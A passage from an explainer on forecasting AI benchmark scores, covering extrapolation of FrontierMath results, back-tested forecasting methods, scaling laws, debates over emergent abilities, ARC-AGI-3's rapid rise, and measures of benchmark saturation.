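a = -0.376 - (-3.892) = 3.52 per year

logit in September 2026 = -0.376 + 0.7 × 3.52 = 2.09

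score in September 2026 = 1 / (1 + exp(-2.09)) = 89%

A straight line through the same two scores gives 40.7 + 0.7 × 38.7 = 68%.

Days after the first score, OpenAI announced a score of 24% for o3. Starting the line from 24% instead of 2.0%, with everything else the same, reduces the slope a from 3.52 to 0.78 and the forecast from 89% to 54%. The line that starts from 2.0% reaches 90% in late September 2026, and the one that starts from 24% reaches it in April 2029.

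The 18.7% that Epoch AI measured for o3 is another possible starting point. OpenAI's and Epoch AI's results differed even more for o3-mini, a smaller model released at the end of January 2025. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, a post by an employee of the European AI Office, compares OpenAI's 32% with Epoch AI's 11%. Epoch AI's lead mathematician attributed OpenAI's higher figure to much longer reasoning time than users could get. The table shows what each starting point implies for September 2026, with both o3 scores dated to the announcement.

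| Starting score | Straight line | Logit line |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0%, before o3 | 68% | 89% |
| 18.7%, o3, Epoch AI's test | 56% | 60% |
| 24%, o3, OpenAI's test | 52% | 54% |
| 11%, o3-mini, Epoch AI's test | 63% | 72% |
| 32%, o3-mini, OpenAI's test | 47% | 48% |

Changing the starting point moves the logit forecast by 41 points, while switching between a straight line and a logit line never moves the forecast by more than 21.

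The starting point has so much influence because frontier scores rise in jumps. A line that begins at 2.0% includes the jump to o3 and the year of progress after it, while one that begins at 24% leaves out the jump, which amounts to assuming that nothing like it will happen again. Extrapolating from the jump alone is worse than either. If the score rises from 2% to 24% in a month and the logit keeps rising at that rate, the score will be 83% a month later.

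A line fitted to a dozen frontier scores averages over the jumps and the periods of little change. In early 2025 FrontierMath had only two or three such scores, and a line through two points fits them perfectly, so the fit cannot be used to estimate the error. A forecaster with so few scores can at least calculate the forecast from several defensible starting points and make the interval wide enough to include all the results.

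The 94% that Todd gives for September 2026 is close to the steepest line's 89% and 40 points above the line from OpenAI's o3 score. But the benchmark was corrected in June 2026, before that score. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that the correction changed 123 problems in these three tiers and removed five, leaving 295. Earlier in the year, the record on the old problems was 50%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the corrected problems, an Epoch AI result reported in The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Some of that difference comes from a better model and some from a better test, so the 94% can't show that 2.0% was the right starting point.

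### Six ways to predict a score

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) made a more systematic attempt in February 2025. They worked at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. They compared six methods on past data, then used one to forecast scores for January 2026.

Each method starts from either a model's release date or its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. The compute figure needs adjusting because developers often train a small model on more text than is efficient, since small models are cheaper to run. Pimpale and colleagues replaced each model's compute with the smallest amount that could have trained a model equally good at predicting text.

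The one-step methods go straight from this input, x, to the benchmark score, y:

y = σ(ax + b)

The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, σ(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(-u)), so with the release date as x this is the logistic curve from above. The two-step methods first predict a measure of general ability, z, and then predict the score from it:

z = cx + d

y = σ(ez + f)

Two inputs, each with no intermediate measure or with one of two, make six methods.

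The first measure of ability is the first principal component of the models' benchmark scores, which is the weighted sum of scores that captures as much as possible of the difference between models. Models that do well on one benchmark mostly do well on the others, so this one number can stand in for all of a model's scores. Earlier research that Pimpale and colleagues cite found that it accounted for about 80% of the variance in benchmark scores. In their own tests, Pimpale and colleagues left the benchmark they were trying to predict out of the sum.

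The second measure is the Elo rating, which comes from chess. On the website Chatbot Arena, users choose which of two models' responses they prefer, and the site calculates ratings from these choices. On the usual scale, a model rated 100 points above another wins about 64% of their comparisons. Elo ratings have no ceiling, whereas the principal component stops rising once models reach the maximum score on all its benchmarks. But a rating only has meaning relative to the other models in the pool, so a forecast that the best model will reach 1,400 is not very informative once those other models have changed.

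Inserting the line for z into the last equation gives y = σ(ecx + ed + f), which is again a logistic curve in x. Going through z does not change the shape of the forecast, but it lets each step use different data. Pimpale and colleagues fitted the first step to frontier models only and the second to all models, including weak ones, assuming that ability and score are related in the same way for weak and frontier models. This helps when only a handful of frontier models have scores on the benchmark.

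### The back-test

A back-test fits a method to older data only and checks its predictions against newer data that are already known. Pimpale and colleagues used 38 models and six benchmarks, including the hardest problems in MATH and a harder successor to MMLU. They sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size, then used each method to predict the second group from the first, the third from the first two, and the fourth from the first three. They measured the error only on frontier models.

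The measure of error is the root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared miss. An error of 0.095 means a typical miss of about 9.5 percentage points, although large misses count for more than they would in a simple average.

| Intermediate measure | Input: training compute | Input: release date |
|---|---|---|
| None (one step) | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Elo | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| First principal component | 0.105 | 0.082 |

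Release date with the principal component did best, followed by release date with Elo. Release date predicted better than training compute, and Pimpale and colleagues suggest this is because the date reflects better training methods as well as growing compute.

The methods differ by one to three points, which may be chance, since the data cover 38 models and few of those were on the frontier when they came out. Some of the scores are also doubtful. Qwen2.5-72B is listed at 1% on the hard MATH problems and its predecessor at 38%, which looks more like a marking error than a loss of ability.

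The main weakness of the method for forecasts one to three years ahead is that it was tested over a short period. The 38 models came out between early 2023 and autumn 2024, about a year and a half, and some of the test periods were only two months long. Pimpale and colleagues say they have little evidence about longer periods. All the models were publicly downloadable, and the six benchmarks were mostly questions and answers. But the team then applied the method to the best commercial models working as agents, which use tools and take many steps to finish a task.

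### The forecasts for January 2026

Pimpale and colleagues used release date and Elo for the real forecasts. Most leading developers no longer publish their training compute, and not every frontier model has results on all the benchmarks needed for a principal component, but almost all frontier models have an Elo rating.

The rating predicts how well a model works with tools less reliably than how well it answers in a chat. In the team's own data, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet have nearly the same ratings, 1,285 and 1,284. But in the same simple harness, GPT-4o solved 21% of SWE-bench Verified and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33%.

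The team made low-effort and high-effort forecasts. The low-effort forecasts used 17 models in a plain harness with a command line, Python, a file editor and a limit of 50 messages. The high-effort forecasts added the best results from public leaderboards, where developers had tuned the harness to the test. With such tuning, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 62.2% on SWE-bench Verified instead of 33%. For RE-Bench, the team had only low-effort scores, which METR supplied.

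The table compares the best scores at the end of 2025 with the median forecasts, both from the AI Digest survey.

| Benchmark | Low-effort forecast | High-effort forecast | Survey median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The high-effort forecasts were 6 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low on Cybench. On both, the formula came slightly closer than the median person in the survey. On Cybench, it was also far better than a forecast that the score would stay at the 35% recorded at the start of the year. Using the formula required no special knowledge of hacking or programming.

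On RE-Bench the formula missed by 0.40, while people's forecasts missed by only 0.03. This was not quite a fair test, because the formula's forecast assumed little effort spent on the harness, while the result is a best score and covers only five of the seven problems. Still, Pimpale and colleagues had expected the best agents to reach the human expert level of 1 around December 2026, and one had passed it by the end of 2025. Their 95% interval for that date, August 2025 to May 2033, contained the result but was too wide to be of much use for planning.

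The forecast took no account of models that reason at length before they answer, which were the main change in AI during the period. Nearly all the models it was based on had improved through larger training runs. Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecasts might be too low because of this omission, or if somebody found better ways to build the harness. Many survey respondents who gave high RE-Bench forecasts expected reasoning models to do well on it. Leaving out reasoning models would explain the errors on Cybench and RE-Bench, but it can't explain why the forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high.

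### Where will the curve flatten?

The logistic curves so far assumed that scores can rise to 100%. If the real ceiling is lower, the formula becomes y = L / (1 + exp(-(at + b))), where L is the ceiling. A forecaster can fit L along with a and b, but early data contain almost no information about L. This is because the curve is nearly exponential at low scores, y ≈ L × exp(at + b), so a lower L with a higher b produces almost the same scores.

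Suppose a benchmark's frontier score is 2% in one year and 5% in the next. The table extends two curves through both points, one with a ceiling of 100% and one with a ceiling of 60%.

| Year | Ceiling 100% | Ceiling 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 12.0% | 11.6% |
| 3 | 25.9% | 23.2% |
| 4 | 47.4% | 37.5% |
| 5 | 70.0% | 48.9% |

In year 2 the curves differ by about one problem on a test of 300, far less than scores vary by chance between runs. Even in year 3 the gap is under three points. A forecast made in year 1 with the wrong curve will have been wrong for some time before the scores are enough to tell which curve was right.

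Assuming a ceiling of 100% can make a forecast score too high when a benchmark contains faulty problems, as the old version of FrontierMath shows. In May 2026 Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. On the rough assumption that no system could score on that third, the ceiling was about 67%, and the score of 40.7% at the end of 2025 meant that AI had solved 61% of the sound problems. With this ceiling, a logit line through the same two scores as before gives 64% on the old problems for September 2026, compared with 89% under a ceiling of 100%. A score of 64% would mean that AI had solved 96% of the sound problems.

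On this assumption, a forecaster who expected 89% would have been about 25 points too high if Epoch AI had not corrected the test. The forecast was close to Todd's 94% because the correction raised the ceiling in time. The straight line does worse after the same adjustment, predicting that AI will solve 102% of the sound problems.

Forecasters can also estimate the ceiling by judging which tasks AI will fail. Epoch AI's reviewer of the AI Digest survey thought in hindsight that 75% had been a reasonable forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025. About a quarter of the problems were at research level, so a model that could solve most of the others would score around 75%. The actual score was 40.7%, and he concluded that the difficulty levels don't separate the problems AI can solve from those it can't. Claude Fable 5's results support his conclusion, with 88% on the research problems of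 Tier 4 and 87% on the easier tiers.

RE-Bench has no natural maximum. Pimpale and colleagues set the ceiling at 1.67, the average of the estimated best possible results on each task. Epoch AI gets 1.82 from a list of such estimates, and some survey respondents forecast scores above 1.82.

An error in the ceiling matters most for forecasts of when a high score will be reached. Pimpale and colleagues expected SWE-bench Verified to reach 90% around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. They calculated the interval by bootstrapping, which meant drawing models at random from their data 10,000 times and fitting the curve to each draw. This shows how much the date depends on which models are in the sample, but the ceiling stayed at 100% in every draw. According to the analyses that Epoch AI cites, 5% to 10% of the tasks are faulty. If 10% of the tasks are impossible,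 the curve approaches 90% without reaching it, so every date in the interval is wrong. A forecast of when the score will pass 60% or 70% depends much less on the ceiling.

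## Can training compute predict scores, even on tests that models still fail?

Growth in training compute gives a reason to expect scores to keep rising, which a curve fitted to release dates does not. Companies train each generation of models with more compute than the last, and more compute usually makes a better model. If the relation between compute and scores is stable, forecasters can estimate future scores from the estimated size of the next training runs.

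### From compute to loss to score

A language model's training compute is roughly 6 × N × D floating-point operations (FLOP), where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of tokens it trains on. Meta's Llama 2 7B has 7 billion parameters and trained on 2 trillion tokens, so its training took about 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP.

During training, the model predicts each token of a text from the ones before it. Its loss is its average error in doing so, calculated as the average of -ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that really came next. If p is always 0.25, the loss is 1.39, and if p is always 0.5, it is 0.69. As compute C grows, loss falls along a smooth curve:

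L = c / C^γ + h

Researchers estimate the constants c, γ and h from small training runs. The constant h is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, because no model can predict text perfectly. This first link is well established. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) cites evidence that such curves hold over more than seven orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

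The link between loss and a benchmark score is weaker. Loss is an average over every token in the text, and only a few of those tokens relate to, say, organic chemistry. Forecasters usually assume an S-curve here as well, with scores rising as loss falls.

David Owen back-tested the whole chain from training compute to benchmark score in Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023). He collected results on MMLU and BIG-Bench, a set of more than 200 language tasks, for 36 model sizes from 11 architectures. Their training compute spanned five orders of magnitude. Owen estimated each model's loss from its parameters and tokens, then fitted an S-curve from loss to score, leaving out the strongest models. Predictions for models with one order of magnitude more compute missed by 6 percentage points on average, and the error grew for predictions further ahead.

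The 6 points apply to averages over many tasks. Single tasks were much less predictable. The error was under 10% on more than half of them but far larger on some, especially multiple-choice tasks. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) explains why multiple choice is hard to predict. The score depends on the probabilities of both the correct option and a few specific wrong ones. A model can become more confident in the right answer and still get the question wrong because the probability of one wrong option rose even more.

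To use Owen's result in a forecast, we have to convert compute into time. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute grows about 5x a year, so a tenfold increase takes ln(10) / ln(5) = 1.4 years. A forecast one to three years ahead covers 0.7 to 2.1 orders of magnitude of compute growth, and the 6-point error applies to the shorter half of that range. The conversion depends heavily on the growth rate. Pimpale and colleagues cite an older estimate that compute doubles every nine months, and at that rate a tenfold increase takes two and a half years.

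Owen's back-test also had the advantage of using the actual sizes of the models it predicted, which real forecasters don't know. Even a good curve leaves uncertainty about timing. Owen expected BIG-Bench scores to pass the human level of 80% at about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, and gave a 90% chance that they would do so by 5 × 10^26. The second figure is about eight times the first, a gap of about 1.3 years if training compute grows 5x a year.

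### Predicting one score from others

Two models with the same training compute can differ a lot in ability, because some developers have better data and methods. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) therefore measures ability directly, using standard benchmark scores for 77 public models from 21 families (a family is a set of models of different sizes from one developer, such as Llama 2). The paper calculates three principal components from these scores, which together account for about 97% of the variation. The first component is the general measure that Pimpale and colleagues later used.

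Calling these ability measures S, Ruan and colleagues' model has two parts:

S = θ × log(C) + ν

score = σ(β × S + α)

The constants θ and ν differ between families, since they describe how efficiently a family turns compute into ability. The constants β and α are the same for every family, so a given level of ability leads to the same score whoever built the model. Within each family, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute (R² above 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit).

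In their main test, Ruan and colleagues fitted the second equation to 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B, then predicted the scores of 30 larger ones. The predictions were accurate, and much better than predictions from compute alone. In another test, they used much weaker models to predict GPT-4's results on two collections of agent tasks. They also published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including one with 405 billion parameters. The predictions were still accurate.

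The method needs the new model's scores on other benchmarks, which limits its use for forecasts one to three years ahead. A developer can use it to predict how a finished model will probably do on a test that nobody has run yet. To apply it to a model that does not exist yet, a forecaster must first predict the model's general ability, as Pimpale and colleagues did from release dates.

### What newer studies find

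Recent work also finds that the link from loss to score is the weak one. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores on only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or followed no clear trend. Small changes in the experiment could also change the trend. On a test of common-sense questions, scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in another, which used different model designs and a different number of answer options.

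Some of this irregularity may disappear over a wider range of models. Lourie and colleagues found one task that showed no trend in a study of models with up to a billion parameters but a clearer trend in a study with a wider range of losses. Outsiders face a further problem because, according to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), the same loss corresponds to the same capability only while the training data stay the same, and companies change their data with every generation.

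Better formulas mainly help developers predict scores for their own training runs. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) predicts accuracy on several popular benchmarks directly from the training budget, without using loss. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the formula with a neural network. Its predictions were off by an average of 1.99 points over 66 tasks, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves. But the network requires a model's detailed losses and its scores from earlier in training, which companies rarely publish for their best models.

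In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimate the best score that developers can get from a given amount of compute, which is closer to what forecasters want to know. They used thousands of public models and six benchmarks. For each benchmark, they drew an S-curve of score against compute, placed so that 98% of the models scored below it. Then they checked whether about 98% of the next period's models also fell below the curve. On four of the six benchmarks, the share stayed within 2 percentage points of 98%.

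This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the measure can show that a curve is too low but hardly ever that it is too high. If the curve is much too high, 100% of the new models fall below it, and the error is still only 2 points. A flat line that ignores compute had an average error of 3.6 points across all six benchmarks, compared with 2.2 for the S-curve. On a second measure, which also penalises curves that are too high, the S-curve's error was about a fifth lower than the flat line's. The periods were also only about three months long, and Zhang and colleagues tested new models only within the range of compute that the old ones had covered. Their result supports forecasts for models within that range, but frontier forecasts usually concern models trained with more compute.

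Mathematics was the clearest exception. Zhang and colleagues estimated the best score for models with 13 billion parameters in 2022 and 2026, the first and last years of their data. On the hardest MATH problems, it rose from 3% to 94%. On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU that depends more on knowledge than MATH does, it rose from 15% to 52%. A forecaster who had the 2022 curve and knew the exact size of every later model would still have missed nearly all of the progress in mathematics.

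*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) tried to separate the effect of compute on MMLU-Pro scores from the effect of everything else, using 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Ten times as much compute raised the logit of the score by 0.79, enough to take a score from 40% to about 60%. Compute explained only 32% of the variation among all the models but 80% to 90% of the performance of the best ones.

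The higher figure may be unreliable. In these data, the best model's training compute grew almost 5,000-fold in two and a half years, while growth of 5x a year would give only about 56-fold. The data start well behind the frontier, which makes the growth in compute look larger than it was. Their best model up to September 2023 is Llama 2 70B, although GPT-4 had come out that March. OpenAI also has not published the training compute of GPT-4.5, the best model at the end of the period.

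The same study shows how far off a forecast for a single model can be. After allowing for compute, developer and release period, Mertens and colleagues found that a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th percentile. By their formula, if the less efficient model scores 40%, the other would score about 70% with the same compute.

### Why compute has become a weaker guide

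As algorithms improve, the same amount of training compute produces higher scores. In Mertens and colleagues' data, methods that spread through the whole field made compute 7.5 times as effective between 2023 and the end of the period. Among major developers, the compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro (corrected for guessing) fell by a factor of 50. A curve fitted to older models therefore predicts scores that are too low for new ones, so a forecaster has to predict progress in algorithms as well as growth in compute.

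Since about the end of 2024, developers have also gained a great deal from methods that the usual compute figure leaves out. That figure covers only pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The finished model can then reason at length before it answers, which takes compute when it is used. For example, o3-mini's two FrontierMath scores can't differ so much because of training compute, which was the same in both tests.

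Outsiders often don't know a model's training compute, so they rely on its release date. Release dates also gave better predictions in Pimpale and colleagues' back-test. Compute is still useful for estimating what would happen if compute growth slowed, which can't be estimated from a line fitted to dates.

### Are sudden jumps real?

All of these methods need scores that have already started to rise. Owen found that steep rises were hard to predict from weak models alone, and for some tasks forecasters have only weak models' results. Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Scores for such an ability stay near the level of guessing over a wide range of compute and then rise steeply.

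"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" lists dozens of tasks on which models did poorly until training compute passed some level. GPT-3 models could hardly add or subtract three-digit numbers until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, and Google's LaMDA models needed about 10^23. On MMLU, models with up to about 10^22 FLOP did no better than guessing, while models with 30 to 50 times as much did far better. Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on it, and its developers suspected the model's design was at fault. Google's PaLM later scored above chance with much the same design and several times the compute.

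In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that the scoring rule creates most of these jumps. Suppose a model has to get all ten steps of a task right, and success on one step does not affect the others. If its chance of success on each step is p, its chance of solving the task is p^10.

| Success per step | Score on ten-step tasks | Expected number solved out of 300 |
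|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.3 |
| 80% | 11% | 32 |
| 95% | 60% | 180 |

The model improves steadily at each step, but its score on whole tasks stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. A small test makes the jump look even sharper. A model that gets each step right half the time has about a 75% chance of solving none of 300 tasks, so it looks as if it has no ability.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested this explanation on GPT-3 models doing arithmetic. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the jump turned into a smooth improvement. When they still counted wrong answers but added many more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed for BIG-Bench appeared under just two scoring rules. One gives a point only if the answer matches the reference exactly, and the other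 only if the model's preferred option is the correct one.

Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation and thought it incomplete, partly because scores also jump on tasks answered in a single step, such as multiple-choice questions. Later experiments partly support them. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored models on MMLU by the probability they gave to the correct option, which can change gradually, and still found a turning point at a certain loss. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models trained on addition that differed only in the random numbers used in training. The models fell into two clusters even on a gradual measure, so whether a model acquires the skill depends partly on chance.

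Reviews such as *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) conclude that scoring rules explain some but not all of the jumps. But much of the evidence for real jumps comes from single training runs. A frontier score is the best of many runs by several companies, so a jump in one run need not produce a jump in the frontier score.

Who is right makes little difference to a forecaster who sees only the final score. The usual methods fail even on the ten-step example, which has no real jump. Suppose the three rows of the table are a year apart and the forecaster knows the first two scores exactly. A straight line through them gives 21% for the third year and a logit line gives 94%, but the actual score is 60%. In practice, the first measured score would probably have been zero, which has no logit, so she could not have drawn the logit line.

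Partial credit would help, but forecasters often can't calculate it. They would need the models' full answers, or the probabilities the models gave to each token, and a sensible way to mark the steps. Wei and colleagues had such data for six BIG-Bench tasks. The loss on the correct answers improved even in small models whose scores were still near chance, but they couldn't tell from this when the scores would start to rise. Partial credit can also measure the wrong thing. If the correct sum is 7,846, the answer 1,846 has only one wrong digit but is useless to anyone who needs the total.

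Ruan and colleagues offer a better method, which uses related tests because they can show progress that the test in question does not. They took four tasks from Wei and colleagues' list, including two-digit multiplication and unscrambling words. They could often use weak models' scores on other benchmarks to predict where scores on a task would rise steeply, even when those models did only slightly better than chance on the task itself. The method needs many models and a set of benchmarks that draw on similar skills, and a really new kind of test may have neither.

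### Does extrapolation miss what AI cannot do yet?

In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Ege Erdil (2025), then a researcher at Epoch AI, argues that this problem goes well beyond individual benchmarks. He accepts that extrapolation is often the more reliable way to predict progress on tasks that AI can already do to some extent, but holds that it badly underestimates progress on tasks that AI can't do at all. His main evidence is historical. A 2016 Harvard Business Review article listed what AI could and couldn't do without mentioning programming, mathematics or answering questions. Anyone who had extended the trends on that list would have predicted only better versions of the AI of 2016.

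Erdil proposes starting from the difficulty of the task instead. The human brain shows that about 10^15 operations per second are enough for any task people can do, and thirty years of life at that rate come to about 10^24 FLOP of training. Developers already have that much compute, but they still need a good enough learning algorithm. Evolution produced one, and Erdil puts an upper limit of 10^45 FLOP on that search. He supposes that people have so far used up to 10^30 FLOP on their own search, that the total will grow 1,000-fold by 2030, and that success is equally likely at each of the 15 orders of magnitude between 10^30 and 10^45. The growth by 2030 covers three of the 15, which gives a 20% chance of human-level AI by then. He halves this to 10% because the model may be wrong, then argues that the real figure should be higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with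 more compute.

Past forecasts support the first half of his argument, since the worst underestimates came when scores were near zero. But forecasts made at that point can hardly be too high, so a fair test would also count the low scores that stayed low. In 2022 Wei and colleagues mentioned dozens of BIG-Bench tasks on which even the largest models did no better than chance, and nobody could know which would be solved next. Scores on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles from 2019, rose slowly from a low start. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) lists ARC-AGI-1 scores of 17% for a program from a 2020 contest and 56% for one from the 2024 contest.

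Erdil's alternative doesn't solve the forecaster's problem either, because it gives a rough probability of human-level AI by 2030 but no way to convert that into a score on a particular test in two years. The probability also depends on how much compute people have used so far and on the assumed upper limit. It falls from 20% to 16% if they have used only 10^26 FLOP, the low end of Erdil's range. Still, his argument is a good reason not to treat a score near zero as a forecast of slow progress.

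### ARC-AGI-3

Scores have recently risen sharply on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small interactive puzzles that ARC Prize released in March 2026. A system has to work out the rules and goal of each puzzle by trial and error. People can solve all the puzzles, but the best AI model at release scored 0.5%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It scored 99.9% on a second harness that gave it more help with memory. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure and compares it with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model.

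No method in use would have predicted this from the March score. A single score doesn't give a slope, so a forecaster would have had to use one from another benchmark. FrontierMath had one of the steepest slopes, with its logit rising by 3.52 during 2025. At that rate, a score of 0.5% would rise to 3% in half a year. Reaching 62.7% in that time required the logit to rise more than three times as fast.

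The scoring rule accounts for part of the jump. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the score for each completed level is the square of the system's efficiency compared with a human baseline. A system that needs eight times as many actions as the person scores (1/8)², or 1.6%, on that level. Each time it halves its actions, its score quadruples, first to 6%, then to 25%, then to 100%. Steady improvement in efficiency therefore looks like a sudden rise in the score, as with the ten-step tasks. But a level that the system fails to complete scores zero, and the total does not show how much of the low score in March came from failure and how much from wasted actions.

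A low score can also partly reflect the test setup. In July 2026, OpenAI reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* that GPT-5.6 Sol did far better with different settings.

The starting score of 0.5% was also low partly because the benchmark's designers looked for tasks that AI still failed. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the benchmark as designed to be "easy for humans, hard for AI". The score therefore gave little information about how hard the tasks would be for the next models. For the previous version of the benchmark, *ARC-AGI-2* warned that scores below 5% were generally not meaningful.

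ARC-AGI-3 therefore supports Erdil's warning, though it is an extreme case. When scores on a new benchmark start near zero, progress on earlier benchmarks is probably a better guide to its future scores than its own first results. The best scores on MATH and FrontierMath each rose by about 40 points within about a year, while those on ARC-AGI-1 took four years to rise by a similar amount. These are well-known tests that attracted a lot of work, so scores on the average new benchmark may rise more slowly. Even so, a two-year forecast that starts from 1% should give a substantial probability to scores above 50%, and some probability to scores that have hardly changed.

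## What happens to a forecast when a test is saturated?

Scores near 100% make forecasting harder because they barely rise even when ability keeps growing. On a logistic curve, equal gains in ability add more and more to a score until it reaches 50%, then less and less. From 50%, successive gains of one logit raise the score to 73%, 88%, 95%, 98% and 99%, so the first gain adds 23 points and the fifth adds about one.

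Suppose the best system scores 95% on a test. One forecaster expects no progress over the next two years, a second expects the logit of the score to rise by 1 a year, and a third expects it to rise by 2 a year. Over the two years, the third expects as large a gain in ability as a rise from 50% to 98%. Yet their forecasts are 95%, 99.3% and 99.9%, so it is easy to be accurate on such a test, and none of them will miss by more than about 5 points, whoever is right about AI. A forecast that a score will reach 95% in 2028 also gives no information about AI's abilities in 2029, because the score can hardly rise further however much AI improves.

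Saturated scores can also distort a trend line. When faulty questions keep the best systems below 100%, a line through their scores flattens, and a forecaster who overlooks the cause will conclude that AI progress has slowed.

### When does a test count as saturated?

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a test saturated when the top models' scores are too close to tell the models apart reliably and are near the highest score the test allows in practice. If the five best systems score 92%, 87%, 81%, 76% and 70%, the test is not saturated despite the high top score, because it still separates them. If the scores are close together but not near the maximum, the paper calls the test stagnated. For example, all the models may be stuck at 40% until a new kind of model pulls ahead.

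A test isn't necessarily saturated when AI passes the human average. ARC-AGI-2 contains only puzzles that at least two human testers solved, and between two and ten people tried each puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025*. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* points out that this rule lets in some puzzles that most people fail. If nine people try a puzzle that only one person in nine can solve, there is a 26% chance that at least two of them solve it. With a human baseline of around 50%, AI could pass the average person and still have about half the points left to gain.

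To measure the first condition, Akhtar and colleagues compare the gap between the best score, s₁, and the fifth-best, s₅, with the gap that luck could produce:

R = (s₁ - s₅) / SE

saturation index = exp(-R²)

SE is the standard error of the difference, roughly the gap to expect by luck between two equally good models. It depends on the two scores and on the number of questions, n:

SE = √((s₁(1 - s₁) + s₅(1 - s₅)) / √n)

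An index near 1 means the gap is well within the noise. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high when the index is 0.7 or above. The table applies the formula to three invented tests with 400 questions each.

| Best score | Fifth-best score | Saturation index |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 92% | 0.86 |
| 60% | 45% | 0.40 |
| 40% | 37% | 0.96 |

The third test gets the highest index although the models fail most of it, because the formula has no separate term for the ceiling and uses the best score so far instead. The index thus measures only how close the top models' scores are to each other. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that it can be high on tests where scores have merely stagnated.

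The formula also treats 400 questions as if there were 20, because it uses √n instead of n. Akhtar and colleagues chose √n so that a few very large tests would not dominate the results. Using n lowers the first test's index from 0.86 to 0.05. When they made the same change to their real data, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category, out of five, though the ranking hardly changed. Their study is therefore better evidence of how benchmarks rank by saturation than of how many are saturated.

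They applied the index to 60 text benchmarks, many of them from the reports AI companies publish with new models, and compared the results with 14 properties of the tests. Saturation was high or very high on 29 of the 60 benchmarks. The share was 43% among benchmarks less than two years old and 55% among those more than five years old, a difference that could be due to chance. The 43% matters more to a forecaster than the difference does, because it means many tests stop separating the best models within the period an ordinary forecast covers.

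Keeping the test questions secret had no visible effect on saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had secret questions, too few to settle the matter. Benchmarks that asked for free answers were no less saturated than multiple-choice ones. Expert-built benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age. Akhtar and colleagues treat this as a real advantage, though they warn that the groups differed in age overall, which makes the comparison less certain.

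Larger tests were also less saturated. This is partly because of the formula, in which more questions mean a smaller SE and so a lower index, but size does help. *A benchmark is a sensor* describes a tradeoff in designing a test with a fixed number of questions. Questions of similar difficulty measure ability precisely but only within a narrow range, while questions of widely varying difficulty cover a wide range but give noisy results because there are few at each level. Adding questions improves precision at every level of difficulty.

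### How long do tests last?

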